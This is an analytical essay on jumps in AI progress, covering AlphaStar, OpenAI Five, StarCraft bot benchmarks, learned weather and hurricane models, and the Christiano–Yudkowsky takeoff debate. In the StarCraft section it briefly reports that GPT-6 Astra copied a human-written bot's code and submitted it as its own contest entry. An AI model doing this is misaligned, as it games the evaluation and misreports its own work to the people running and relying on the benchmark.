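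AlphaStar still didn't play under quite the same conditions as a person. It received a list of units instead of an image, never mis-clicked, and could select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can. Canaan (2019) argues that no game offers a completely fair comparison, because a program would need something close to a human body and upbringing to compete on equal terms. That standard is too high to be useful. TLO, who had joined the project as an adviser and co-author, said the new version did not feel superhuman and seemed fair.

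| | December 2018 | January 2019 | Later in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | TLO and MaNa | MaNa | Players on the European online ladder |
| View of the map | Everything its units could see | Camera | Camera |
| Races it could play | Protoss | Protoss | All three |
| Training time | Up to 14 days | 7 days | 44 days |
| Result | Won 10–0 | Lost 0–1 | Grandmaster with each race |

The final version played anonymously on Blizzard's online system, against people who had opted in to the experiment. Its ratings were 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. On average, these ratings placed it above 99.8% of about 90,000 active European players and in the Grandmaster league, which holds the top 200 players in each region.

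That was still below the best professionals, and the ratings allow a rough estimate of how far. Vinyals and colleagues use this approximation of Blizzard's rating model:

chance of winning = Φ((r − s) / 568)

Here r and s are the two players' ratings, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. TLO's rating was 6,336, so AlphaStar would have had about a 46% chance of beating him as Protoss, 31% as Terran and 19% as Zerg. These figures are uncertain because each of AlphaStar's ratings is based on only a few dozen games. But even as Protoss, AlphaStar seems to have been no better than TLO, and MaNa ranked higher than TLO.

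The ladder results are also little help in predicting how AlphaStar would do against someone who had time to study it, which Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge they did not measure. In the recordings Korzekwa saw, the program sometimes trapped its own units behind its buildings or kept following a plan that was plainly failing. In DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (October 2019), MaNa said he could still spot weaknesses.

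### The cost, and whether it came early

DeepMind trained each of the 12 agents in the league on 32 TPUs for 44 days:

12 × 32 × 44 = 16,896 TPU-days

AlphaStar's training would have taken about 46 years on a single TPU, not counting the ordinary processors that ran 16,000 games at once for each agent. The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* (2019) put the cost of such training on rented computers at over $3 million. Pluribus, the poker program from the same year, needed about $144 worth of computing for its main strategy. Once trained, AlphaStar could play on one consumer graphics card.

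The paper lists 42 authors. No university group working on StarCraft had comparable staff or computing power, so this case fits better than poker with the idea that a large lab's resources matter. But Tencent's *TStarBot-X* (2020), which built on AlphaStar's published techniques and added its own improvements, played competitively against Master and Grandmaster players with orders of magnitude less computation than AlphaStar. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) points out that two such follow-ups saved resources partly by playing only games in which both sides used the same race.

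Forecasts are the only remaining way to judge whether AlphaStar came early, and they suggest it came somewhat earlier than expected. In early 2019, Korzekwa asked friends, colleagues and other acquaintances when they had expected a program this good. Of the 20 who gave usable answers, eight had expected it around then, seven later and one earlier, while four had no expectation. The average expected date, weighted by expertise, was nine months after the actual one. Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that he had not expected essentially superhuman play for perhaps another couple of years.

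These answers probably understate the surprise. By 2019 DeepMind had publicly been working on StarCraft II for two years, and some respondents may have predicted an earlier win because of it. A forecast from before November 2016 would be a better basis for judging the effect of a large lab's entry. Experts surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance that a program would beat the best players by 2021 using only video of the screen, a harder task that AlphaStar did not attempt.

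### OpenAI Five

OpenAI took on Dota 2, a game that had received hardly any research, even less than StarCraft. Each player on a five-person team controls one character, called a hero. OpenAI Five used one learning agent per hero and trained all five together with a standard reinforcement learning method on a much larger scale than usual. It beat a professional team and, according to Vinyals and colleagues, 99.4% of online players.

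OpenAI had simplified some of the rules and allowed only some of the heroes. Its agents also used hand-written code for certain tasks and did not have to move a camera. Vinyals and colleagues were describing a rival's work, but these restrictions make the result harder to compare with professional play. OpenAI Five shows that a large lab could reach professional level quickly in a new game. It does not show how much faster the lab was than smaller groups would have been, because there were almost no earlier Dota 2 programs to compare it with.

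### StarCraft programs since 2019

No program appears to have beaten the very best StarCraft II professionals in the full game under human-like limits. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, 2023) makes the strongest claim, describing its program as superhuman and better than AlphaStar, with a small fraction of the training resources. But the comparison covers only games between two Protoss players. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) still included beating the best players from screen video alone among the milestones for researchers to forecast. So large gains did not continue for two years after AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, as they had after AlphaGo's first win.

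Brood War bots have continued to compete with one another. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) names Stardust, a Protoss bot that Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen developed in 2020, as the strongest bot written by a person. The benchmark gives a language model one hour to write a bot, then tests that bot against human-written ones. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, won only 7% of its games against Stardust and two other leading bots.

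The one-hour limit explains part of that gap. In a separate, ongoing contest earlier that month, GPT-6 Astra downloaded Stardust's code and entered it as its own bot, according to IT之家's *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (2026). McPheeters removed the copied code and said a few hours later the repaired bot could beat top-level entrants.

Language models do much worse when they control the game themselves. In Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench*, none played above beginner level. The top-ranked model won all 18 of its games against other models while making about 13 actions a minute, whereas professionals make hundreds. Neither benchmark included professional players, so they do not show how much Brood War bots have narrowed the gap with professionals since 2018.

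## Weather forecasting: a later case that tests the pattern

After AlphaFold 2's success in 2020, AlQuraishi tried to work out which problems DeepMind would take up next, so that academic researchers could avoid competing with it. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, he listed four things that seemed to attract the company:

- a problem prominent enough to make a splash
- a clear goal and a clear measure of success
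- a difficulty that lies mainly in machine learning
- plentiful data that cover most of the problem

He drew the list from cases such as Go, StarCraft and proteins. He also suggested that other organisations could make similar "fast and focused" efforts elsewhere, perhaps on some problems in climate science. Weather forecasting is a good test of the list because most of the progress in applying machine learning to it came after he wrote the list.

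Weather forecasting was a prominent problem with well-established scores and decades of data. Whether it met the third condition was much less clear in 2020, because it still relied on physics, while protein structure prediction had become almost entirely a machine learning problem. Climate fits the list less well. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) points out that climate models have to project conditions outside recent experience, so past records are not representative of what they must predict.

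### A crowded field with a neglected method

A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses a supercomputer to solve the equations for the flow of air and heat. The usual benchmark is HRES, a model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its grid points are about 9 kilometres apart, and a ten-day forecast takes about an hour to produce.

In *WeatherBench 2*, Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023) attribute decades of steady improvement in weather forecasts to faster computers, better observations and better physics. Tropical cyclone forecasts have gained about one day of lead time per decade over the last 20 years, so a three-day forecast becomes as good as a two-day forecast was ten years earlier. They also cite estimates that useful forecasts for the middle latitudes now reach about 10 days ahead and could in principle reach about 15. Better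 models would have to close roughly half of that gap, and better knowledge of the starting conditions would have to close the rest.

So the problem was not neglected, and progress had not reached a plateau, but one method was neglected. Although forecasters had long used statistics alongside their physics models, hardly anyone had tried to replace the physics with a model that learned directly from past weather how the atmosphere changes. A few attempts in 2018 and 2019 led to WeatherBench, a public test released in 2020 with shared data and scores. The first learned models tested on it used coarse grids, with points about 200 to 600 kilometres apart, and none came close to the physics models.

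### How a learned model steps the weather forward

Most learned models train on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, or reconstruction, of past weather. ECMWF makes a short forecast with a physics model, corrects it with observations from a 12-hour period, and repeats this from the corrected state. The result is a complete hourly picture of the global atmosphere since 1940.

DeepMind's model GraphCast, which Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, describe, takes the current weather and the weather six hours earlier and predicts the weather six hours ahead:

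X(t + 6h) = X(t) + f(X(t), X(t − 6h))

X holds 227 values, such as temperature, wind and humidity at different heights, for each of about a million grid points. The neural network, f, predicts how much each value will change. GraphCast then uses this prediction as the current weather for the next step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

The network computes on a mesh of 40,962 points spread evenly over the globe. It first transfers the values from the grid to the mesh. Then, in each of 16 rounds, every mesh point combines its information with that of the points linked to it. Some links are short and others very long, so distant regions can influence each other within a few rounds. Finally, the network converts the result into changes to the values on the grid.

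Training GraphCast reduces the squared difference between its forecast and ERA5. DeepMind first trained it on single steps, then gradually extended this to 12 steps, or three days, which made its longer forecasts more accurate. The finished model produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one TPU.

### From one person's model to GraphCast

Learned models caught up with the physics models within a year. *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks* (Keisler, February 2022) presented a model built by one person. Training took five and a half days on a single GPU and cost about $370. On a fairly coarse grid, the model generally did better than the US weather service's main global model and slightly worse than ECMWF's.

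Larger teams followed the same year, including groups at the chip maker Nvidia, which led work on FourCastNet, and the Chinese technology company Huawei, which built Pangu-Weather.

| Model | Released | Grid spacing | Training | Result against physics models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler's | February 2022 | 1° | 1 GPU for 5.5 days | Better than the US model, slightly below ECMWF's |
| FourCastNet | February 2022 | 0.25° | – | Approached ECMWF's for a few variables |
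| Pangu-Weather | November 2022 | 0.25° | 192 GPUs for 16 days | Better than HRES on standard scores |
| GraphCast | December 2022 | 0.25° | 32 TPUs for 4 weeks | Better than HRES on 90% of targets |

The 90% is a share of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. GraphCast's error was about 7% to 14% lower than HRES's on the headline measure, which describes the large-scale pressure pattern. HRES did better mainly in the stratosphere, which matters less for everyday weather. GraphCast also beat Pangu-Weather on 99.2% of the 252 targets reported in the Pangu-Weather paper.

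Such comparisons can favour the learned model, because ERA5 may include observations made up to nine hours after a forecast's starting time. Lam and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing starting times for which both models had only three hours of later observations. Keisler made a rougher correction by treating each forecast as if it had started six hours later, which reduced its counted lead time by six hours.

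### Blurred forecasts and weak storms

Training on squared error rewards a model for hedging. Suppose a storm with winds of 40 metres per second is equally likely to hit town A or town B, and the other town will be calm. A forecast that picks A is exactly right half the time and wrong by 40 in both towns the other half:

average squared error = (0 + 40² + 40²) / 2 = 1,600

A forecast of 20 in both towns is never right, but its squared error is always 20² + 20² = 800. The model therefore learns to predict a weak, spread-out storm that cannot happen. Its forecasts blur more at longer range because the weather is less certain.

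GraphCast may therefore have beaten HRES only because physics models don't blur their forecasts in this way. Lam and colleagues tested this by blurring each model's forecasts by the amount that most reduced its errors. GraphCast still did better on 88% of the targets, so blurring explains little of its lead on these scores. Blurring matters more to someone who needs to know how bad a storm could get.

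One remedy is to produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of possible weather. Weather centres have done this with physics-based models since the 1990s, but each forecast takes a lot of computation. DeepMind's next major model, GenCast, learned to generate ensembles. An anonymous referee in the *Peer Review File* (2026) for a later DeepMind paper treats GenCast as the state of the art that the new model had to beat.

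Storm strength has remained a problem for other learned models. ECMWF now runs its own learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics model. In the 2025 hurricane season, AIFS predicted storms' paths better than the physics model, but its forecasts of their strength were worse than assuming typical values, according to Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, describe a persistent tendency among AI models to underestimate storm strength. ECMWF introduced a correction in August 2026 that cut the error to about a third of its previous size in tests on the 2025 storms, but it does not yet apply to the AIFS ensemble.

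Rain forecasts are also hard to judge. Lam and colleagues left rain out of their comparison because ERA5's rainfall data contain known biases, which a model trained on those data may learn.

### DeepMind's hurricane model

DeepMind dealt with storm strength by adding records of past storms to its global weather training data. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes the model, WeatherNext Cyclones, which was trained on the position, strength and size of nearly 5,000 storms. On average, its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

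Meteorologists had thought that predicting a storm's strength required a very fine grid, because strength depends on small-scale processes near the centre. WeatherNext Cyclones works from data with points 28 kilometres apart, and DeepMind's researchers say they do not fully understand why this is enough.

The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in its forecasts in June 2025. In 2026 it added DeepMind's model to some of the combined forecasts its specialists consult, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Through 6 September 2026, the model was up to 30% more accurate than the center's official forecasts at predicting storms' paths five days ahead, and about as accurate at predicting their strength. In October, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's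 correctly predicted a path to the western Florida Panhandle from the start (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026).

These results are stronger evidence than tests on past storms, since nobody could have tuned the model to storms that hadn't happened yet. But Lowry reports that DeepMind's forecasts shifted sharply from one run to the next before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii, even though the model's average error was the lowest. The center's forecasters give up some accuracy for steadier forecasts, because people have to plan evacuations around them.

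### Whether forecasts jumped

Google DeepMind equates the extra day with a decade of earlier progress. AI Impacts' formula gives the same answer, because DeepMind compared its model with physics models on the same storms, so there are no further years to subtract:

1 day ÷ 0.1 days per year = 10 years ahead of trend

This just reaches AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate jump and is about the same size as the jump in Go. But the gain came from more than one model. GraphCast had already predicted cyclone paths better than HRES at lead times from 18 hours to nearly five days, so WeatherNext Cyclones must have improved less on the best earlier learned models than on the physics models. It seems more accurate to say that learned models gained about a decade on the old trend over three or four years.

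The size of the improvement also depends on how it is measured. In 2026, DeepMind's model was clearly better than the Hurricane Center's official forecasts at predicting storms' paths, but no better at predicting their strength. Those forecasts can draw on DeepMind's model, so the comparison may understate what the model added. A referee also objected that the published test counted only storms for which every model made a prediction, which could favour a model that makes few predictions and misses many storms. For ordinary weather, GraphCast's error was 7% to 14% lower than that of the best physics model, which is a real gain but does not translate directly into days of lead time.

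The jump is much clearer against the trend of learned models alone. For about three years they fell far short of the physics models, then within ten months they matched some and passed the best. The earlier record is too short and too mixed to show how many years ahead of the trend this was. Someone who extrapolated from it in 2021 would probably have expected learned models to lag for much longer, and would have been more wrong than someone who extrapolated from the record of all forecasts.

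### How much a large lab was needed

Keisler's model is the best evidence that matching a good physics model did not require a large lab. It came ten months before GraphCast, and Rasp and colleagues say GraphCast built on it. In protein prediction, by contrast, the academic program trRosetta matched the first AlphaFold only after DeepMind had explained its method.

Keisler credits much of the improvement over earlier learned models to representing the atmosphere in more detail. The model tracked 78 values at each grid point, while the two best earlier ones predicted fewer than five. This was possible partly because Keisler had a GPU with more memory and had run many small experiments to find how training should weight errors in different variables. Other researchers could have made most of these changes a year or two earlier, though perhaps on a coarser grid.

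Keisler's model, however, drew heavily on a 2021 technique for simulating physical systems with graph neural networks, and three of that technique's four inventors later worked on GraphCast. The model also depended on ERA5, which took a large public institution and a physics model to produce. Learned forecasts still start from an estimate of the current weather that physics models help make. Lam and colleagues write that their approach should not be regarded as a replacement for traditional methods.

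DeepMind's team turned a model that was roughly competitive into one that beat HRES on most measures. GraphCast's grid had 16 times as many points as Keisler's, and its training took far more computing power:

32 TPUs × 28 days = 896 TPU-days, against 5.5 GPU-days

The chips differ, so the ratio of about 160 is only a rough guide. Even this budget was soon unnecessary. FuXi, a learned model released in 2023, used the same grid spacing as GraphCast and trained for about eight days on eight GPUs. Rasp and colleagues report that FuXi's scores were similar to those of ECMWF's averaged ensemble up to 15 days ahead.

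AlQuraishi's list therefore predicted fairly well where DeepMind would go, but it would not have predicted that one person could make most of the progress first. Huawei's model had also outperformed HRES on standard scores a month before DeepMind released GraphCast, so learned models would probably have overtaken physics models at about the same time without DeepMind. DeepMind's contribution is harder to replace in hurricane forecasting, where ECMWF had a good learned model in 2025 but still got storms' strength badly wrong.

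## What explains the jumps: attention, timing, computing power or method

Every successful team had people, a method, data and computing power, so it is easy to credit any one of these afterwards. Comparing the cases helps narrow down the explanation. Five of the seven advances below allow at least a rough estimate in years.

| Case | Trend before | Measure of success | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
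| Go: AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero | About a stone a year, slower after 2011 | Elo rating | 6 for the first version, 10 to 14 for the last |
| Chess: AlphaZero | 54 Elo points a year | Elo rating | About 1, a low estimate |
| Proteins: AlphaFold | Flat for ten years, then rising | GDT_TS | 1.6 |
| Proteins: AlphaFold 2 | Rising quickly | GDT_TS | About 8, against a forecast |
| No-limit poker: DeepStack and Libratus | One earlier match against professionals | Win rate per hand | No sound estimate |
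| StarCraft II: AlphaStar | Almost no record | Rank among human players | No sound estimate |
| Weather: learned models | One day of lead time per decade for cyclones | Forecast error | About 10, spread over several years |

The resources behind these advances varied much more than the results did.

| Case | Team | Training computation | Data or simulator | Earlier ideas it used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
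| AlphaGo | 15 to 20 people | 50 GPUs for 29 days, plus self-play games | 160,000 human games and an exact simulator | Monte Carlo tree search, move-predicting networks |
| AlphaZero | – | 5,000 TPUs for 9 hours to generate games | Exact simulator | AlphaGo Zero's method |
| AlphaFold | About 10 people | 40 GPU-days per network | 29,000 protein domains | Co-evolution, residual networks |
| AlphaFold 2 | 18 joint first authors | 128 TPU cores for 11 days | About 100,000 distinct proteins, billions of sequences | Co-evolution, end-to-end training |
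| DeepStack | University groups | 175 core-years, plus half a GPU-year | Exact simulator | Regret minimisation, safe solving |
| Libratus | Two researchers | 25 million core hours, including tests | Exact simulator | Regret minimisation, safe solving |
| AlphaStar | 42 authors | 384 TPUs for 44 days | 971,000 human games and an official interface | Imitation, self-play |
| Keisler's weather model | One person | 1 GPU for 5.5 days | Reconstructed weather since 1940 | Graph networks for simulating physics |

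### Attention

If a large lab's attention were enough to cause a jump, most entries should have produced one. Several did not.

Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu did most of the work on darkforest, Facebook's Go program, starting in May 2015, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017). It came third in one computer tournament in 2016 and second in another. In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, Tian and Zhu (2015) rated it level with Zen and Crazy Stone, the best programs apart from AlphaGo. This is weak evidence against attention as the explanation, because a team of two is hardly larger than the teams behind Zen and Crazy Stone.

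Facebook's failure in StarCraft: Brood War is harder to dismiss. It had a proper team working on the game and still finished behind Samsung in a 2018 contest whose bots were all far below professional level. A month later AlphaStar beat two professionals at StarCraft II, so suitable learning methods existed by then. DeepMind trained a network on human games from the start, while Facebook began with hand-written rules.

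The protein competition CASP14 allows the clearest comparison, since every group faced the same targets. CASP's *TS Analysis*, the official ranking of 146 groups, lists six entries from the Chinese technology company Tencent under the name tFold. The best came sixth with a summed score of 65, just behind Yang Zhang's university group on 69 and far behind AlphaFold 2 on 244. The search company Baidu came 85th. Microsoft also took part but produced nothing comparable to AlphaFold 2. Tencent's entries suggest a serious effort, but it did roughly as well as a good academic group.

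Jumps also occurred without a large lab's attention. University groups made the main advance in poker, and Keisler built a competitive weather model alone. Jumps can also occur on problems that were not neglected. *Performance Trends in AI* (srconstantin, 2017) describes deep learning as a discontinuous advance in speech recognition. AlQuraishi points out in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that IBM, for one, had worked on speech recognition for decades.

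The best evidence for attention has been the contrast between Go, which few people had worked on, and chess, where AlphaZero gained only about a year. But chess programs may have had little room left to improve. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), from a university centre for technology policy, cites research by Ken Regan that puts perfect play at a rating of around 3,600. Stockfish was then at about 3,400, and the best programs had been gaining about 50 points a year:

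(3,600 − 3,400) ÷ 50 = 4 years

On these figures, even a perfect player would have been only four years ahead of Stockfish. Regan's estimate of the ceiling is uncertain, and Stockfish's developers have kept measuring gains in their own tests. Still, a ten-year jump may not have been possible in chess, however neglected the game had been.

So a large lab's entry is a poor predictor of a jump. Having a sizable team work full time on the problem for years seems to matter more, but Tencent's result suggests that this may not be enough either.

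### Timing

Most of the advances came soon after someone had made an important method or tool available.

| Case | What had recently appeared | Time until the advance |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Strong move-predicting networks, late 2014 | 10 months |
| AlphaFold | Residual networks for predicting contacts, 2016 | 2 years |
| Poker | Safe solving during play, 2014 | About 2 years |
| StarCraft II | Official interface and recorded games, 2017 | 16 months |
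| Keisler's weather model | A graph-network technique for simulation, 2021 | About 1 year |

These delays are only suggestive, since almost any successful project has a recent ingredient. Rivals' progress is better evidence. According to a University of Alberta timeline, DeepMind and the University of Edinburgh independently built networks that predicted expert Go moves. DeepMind's early network, playing without search, won 11% of its games against Pachi. About a year later, AlphaGo's network won 85%, and a network built by Tian and Zhu, two people at Facebook, won 73%. Tian and Zhu had therefore made most of the same improvement as DeepMind in about the same time.

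Other researchers were close to some of the ideas in AlphaFold 2. AlQuraishi writes in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that his group had spent two years on networks that work directly on atoms in three dimensions, as he believed AlphaFold 2 did. Progress was slow because these networks needed so much computation, and he found it painful that DeepMind succeeded first.

Timing therefore helps explain when the jumps came, and it limits how much credit the winner deserves. If a rival would have reached the same result a year later, the lab brought the advance forward by only one year, even if the result was ten years ahead of the old trend. The first table gives only how far each result was ahead of the old trend.

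Timing does not explain why some groups got further than others. Facebook had the same opportunity in Go as DeepMind, and every group at CASP14 could use the same public data. Timing also cannot be fully separated from attention, because labs choose problems that look ready. AlQuraishi's list of what attracts DeepMind includes plentiful data and problems whose main difficulty is machine learning. If labs mostly enter when a problem is ready, some of the progress that follows would have happened without them. Before then, attention may produce little progress, as the long plateau in protein structure prediction suggests.

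### Computing power

OpenAI observes that gains from hardware and from more efficient algorithms multiply. If a lab uses 16 times as much computation and its method needs only a quarter as much for the same result, the combined effect is

16 × 4 = 64 times, or six doublings

Four of the doublings come from hardware and two from the method. This split is valid only if the older method could have used the extra hardware equally well, and in these cases it often could not.

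AlphaGo's tests on different machines show how much of its first gain depended on the hardware it used during play. The ratings are from Silver and colleagues, and the last column converts the lead over Crazy Stone into years of progress at the earlier trend of 200 points a year.

| AlphaGo's hardware | Elo | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | 2,181 | 252 | 1.3 |
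| 48 CPUs, 2 GPUs | 2,738 | 809 | 4.0 |
| 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 | 961 | 4.8 |
| 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,140 | 1,211 | 6.1 |

With one GPU, AlphaGo was barely ahead of the trend, perhaps because its two networks had to share the chip. Adding a second GPU to the machine tripled its lead, bringing it to two-thirds of the full program's lead. The large cluster added only about a year over the best single machine.

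Later versions of AlphaGo needed less hardware to play. A chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) rates the chips behind the first AlphaGo at over 40,000 watts and those behind the version that beat Lee Sedol at about 10,000. AlphaGo Zero was far stronger and needed only four chips.

Training was a larger obstacle for small groups. AlphaGo's policy network took three weeks to learn from human games and another day of self-play, and its value network took a week, each on 50 GPUs:

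50 × (21 + 1 + 7) = 1,450 GPU-days

Facebook's network took about two weeks to train on four GPUs, or 56 GPU-days. DeepMind used about 26 times as many GPU-days, not counting the 30 million games it generated for the value network. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* estimates that AlphaGo Zero, then the largest training run, probably cost about $10 million. According to the same essay, the computation used in the largest runs grew about tenfold a year, while the price of computation fell tenfold only every four to twelve years. Most of the growth therefore came from larger budgets, so computing power partly reflects attention.

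The other cases varied widely in how much computation they needed. No university group working on StarCraft could have paid for AlphaStar's training. The first AlphaFold, Keisler's model and DeepStack needed far less computation, so adjusting for it would remove little of their gains.

But a project needed more resources than its final run used. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi argues that DeepMind probably would not have found the first AlphaFold's simple design without the computers and people to try ideas quickly. Copying a system takes fewer resources partly because the builders already know what works.

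### Method

Every advance needed a better method, though the lab's own contribution was often smaller than the result suggests. In Go, the part of AlphaGo that predicted human moves received the most public attention, but it was no more accurate than Tian and Zhu's network. AlphaGo's best policy network predicted the next human move 57.0% of the time, and Tian and Zhu's did so 57.1% of the time on a similar set of games.

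Facebook's program lacked a value network to judge positions, and it had not improved through self-play. The value network added 474 Elo points to AlphaGo's strength, more than two years of progress at the earlier rate. Even without it, AlphaGo was nearly 500 points above Crazy Stone. Facebook's program played at about Crazy Stone's level, although its move predictor was as accurate as AlphaGo's. The rest of the difference therefore probably came from hardware and from how well the search used the network.

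Tian and Zhu had also tried a residual network and found that it learned faster, but they mention it in one sentence among several other experiments. DeepMind had the people and time to build a new program around the idea, and the same type of network later made AlphaGo Zero much stronger.

At CASP14, the other leading groups were using a method DeepMind had already replaced. Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, a doctoral student's account of the meeting, reports that Baker's and Zhang's groups had adopted many of the first AlphaFold's ideas. They predicted relations between pairs of residues and then used their own software to find a matching shape. One of Tencent's entries came first in the separate ranking for predicting contacts, according to CASP. AlphaFold 2 produced the shape directly, so leading in contact prediction was no longer enough to lead in structure prediction.

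Method alone comes closest to a full explanation in poker, where two university groups improved safe solving and used it to beat professionals. It also explains much of the jump in weather forecasting. In Go and protein structure, DeepMind gained most of its lead by combining ideas from several groups, adding some of its own and testing the result at length. StarCraft is hard to judge because nobody else attempted the same thing with similar resources.

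A method that was ready to use seems to have been necessary in every case, and a large team let one group do much more with it. Computing power was decisive for StarCraft and the later Go programs, but not in general.

### AlQuraishi's account of DeepMind

Every large single-company lead in these cases was DeepMind's, so something about DeepMind in particular may matter. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi's first explanation is the individual people. He objects to treating the AlphaFold team as interchangeable and thinks different people, even within DeepMind, would probably have produced a different result.

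He thinks resources helped, but that the way DeepMind organises research mattered more. Its researchers are professionals with few administrative duties who have mastered at least one discipline. They stay in the same job for years, whereas university laboratories constantly lose students and postdoctoral researchers as they finish their training. DeepMind's researchers also share one goal. Eighteen people could be joint first authors of the AlphaFold 2 abstract because DeepMind, unlike a university career, did not require each of them to build a separate reputation.

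AlQuraishi knew the field well and his explanation is plausible, though he calls it "armchair sociology". The Oxford student broadly agrees with it but refers to AlQuraishi's earlier post, so the agreement adds little independent support.

One success cannot show which of these features mattered. If the particular people were decisive, another organisation could copy DeepMind's structure and still fail. Tencent and Baidu presumably also employed permanent professional staff, but they did not come close to AlphaFold 2. Working at a university, Brown and Sandholm built a program that beat top poker professionals, so DeepMind's structure is not always necessary. A better test would be to follow several similar teams from the start, including ones that later fail, and record how each works before anyone knows the result.

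AlQuraishi also thinks this way of working has drawbacks. It is good for answering questions but not for finding them, and in most of biology the interesting part is deciding what to ask. He suspects that if the work had taken ten years instead of four, several laboratories would have published more ideas along the way, some of them useful for other problems. Once DeepMind had an answer, it became hard to publish a different approach. He would still rather have AlphaFold 2 than those ideas.

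### A higher level or a faster rate

A jump can raise the level of performance once, or it can start a period of faster progress. If a score rises by L points at once and then returns to its old rate of r points a year, the lead over the old trend stays at

L ÷ r years

If the rate instead becomes k times the old one, the lead after t years is

(k − 1) × t years

Suppose a field has been improving by 2 points a year. A one-time gain of 20 points puts it ten years ahead of that trend, and it stays ten years ahead if the old rate then resumes. If the rate doubles instead, the field is one year ahead after one year and ten years ahead after ten, and its lead keeps growing. A forecaster who sees only the first result cannot tell which of these has happened.

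After the first AlphaFold, AlQuraishi leaned towards thinking the jump was a one-off. He wrote in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that "a DeepMind joins the field for the first time only once", and that the benefit of its excellent engineering might not recur. In the next round, DeepMind's lead instead grew from 1.6 years to about eight.

Go followed a similar course. AlphaGo's rating rose from 3,144 in October 2015 to 5,185 two years later:

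(5,185 − 3,144) ÷ 2 ≈ 1,020 points a year

This was about five times the earlier rate, though games between versions of AlphaGo probably inflate the figure. The lab's entry therefore brought only part of the gain in both fields.

Neither burst lasted. DeepMind stopped developing AlphaGo, and scores for single proteins soon approached their ceiling. AlQuraishi had predicted in 2020 that DeepMind would run out of large, well-defined problems in the area and divide its researchers among smaller ones. The company did break up the AlphaFold team in 2026, though partly for other reasons.

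The games show even less sign of a lasting change in pace. Ordinary development of Stockfish closed AlphaZero's measured lead within about three years. Brown moved on from poker after Pluribus, and no StarCraft program has clearly surpassed AlphaStar in the full game. These fields kept their higher level because the published methods remained useful, but progress slowed once the team left or the score had little room to rise.

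Weather forecasting is the most likely exception. Several groups are still competing, and hurricane forecasts have improved considerably since GraphCast. But the US National Hurricane Center has used AI models for only two seasons, which is too short a record to establish that forecasts are improving faster than before.

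## How typical such jumps are: the dispute and the base rates

Go and protein structure each moved about a decade ahead of their trends, but a forecaster cannot infer from two successes how often to expect another. That frequency was the main subject of the 2021 discussion in which Christiano estimated AlphaGo's lead. He and Yudkowsky agreed that Go programs had improved unusually fast but disagreed about which other fields could do the same.

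Christiano and Yudkowsky were mainly arguing about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, so people would see the change coming. Yudkowsky expected little or no such warning. Both looked to the history of technology for support.

### When a field becomes an industry

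Christiano places technologies on a scale from innovation to industry. An innovation comes from a few people, and at first it works badly and seldom matters much. If it proves useful, more people and money go into it until the easy improvements run out. Progress then comes from many small steps, which makes it easier to predict. Semiconductors are at the industry end, and Go programs were near the innovation end, since one programmer had done most of the work on Zen. Christiano expects a jump when a large lab takes over a record that individuals used to set, though he thinks the jump is usually worth only a few years of progress.

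A simple model shows why earlier spending matters. Suppose every doubling of the total money ever spent on a problem brings the same improvement, and a lab starts a $70 million project. If earlier researchers had spent $10 million, the project raises the total to $80 million, which is three doublings. If they had spent $10 billion, the same project adds about a hundredth of a doubling.

Christiano also argues that valuable problems attract investment. If a sudden advance on a problem would transform the economy, many companies should already be working on that problem by the time the advance becomes possible. Large jumps should therefore occur mostly on the problems that matter least. He pointed to translation, self-driving cars and image recognition as fields with many researchers and slow, steady gains. He estimated that even the field of language models was still thousands of times smaller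 than semiconductors in 2021, so he expected its progress to become smoother as spending grew.

### Small changes with large effects

Yudkowsky replied that AlphaGo contained very little new technology but still broke the trend. Its parts, such as tree search and networks that predict moves, had earlier versions, but these do not form a smooth series on a graph of playing strength. In his view, a small technical difference can produce a huge difference in results, and knowing that the parts improved gradually does not help much in predicting when this will happen.

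One of his comparisons was the first nuclear reactor. In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the one before. After 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons has changed by a factor of

k^10,000

If k is 0.999, the number falls to about 1/22,000 of its original size, while if k is 1.001, it grows to about 22,000 times its original size. An engineer who raised k steadily would see almost nothing happen until k passed 1.

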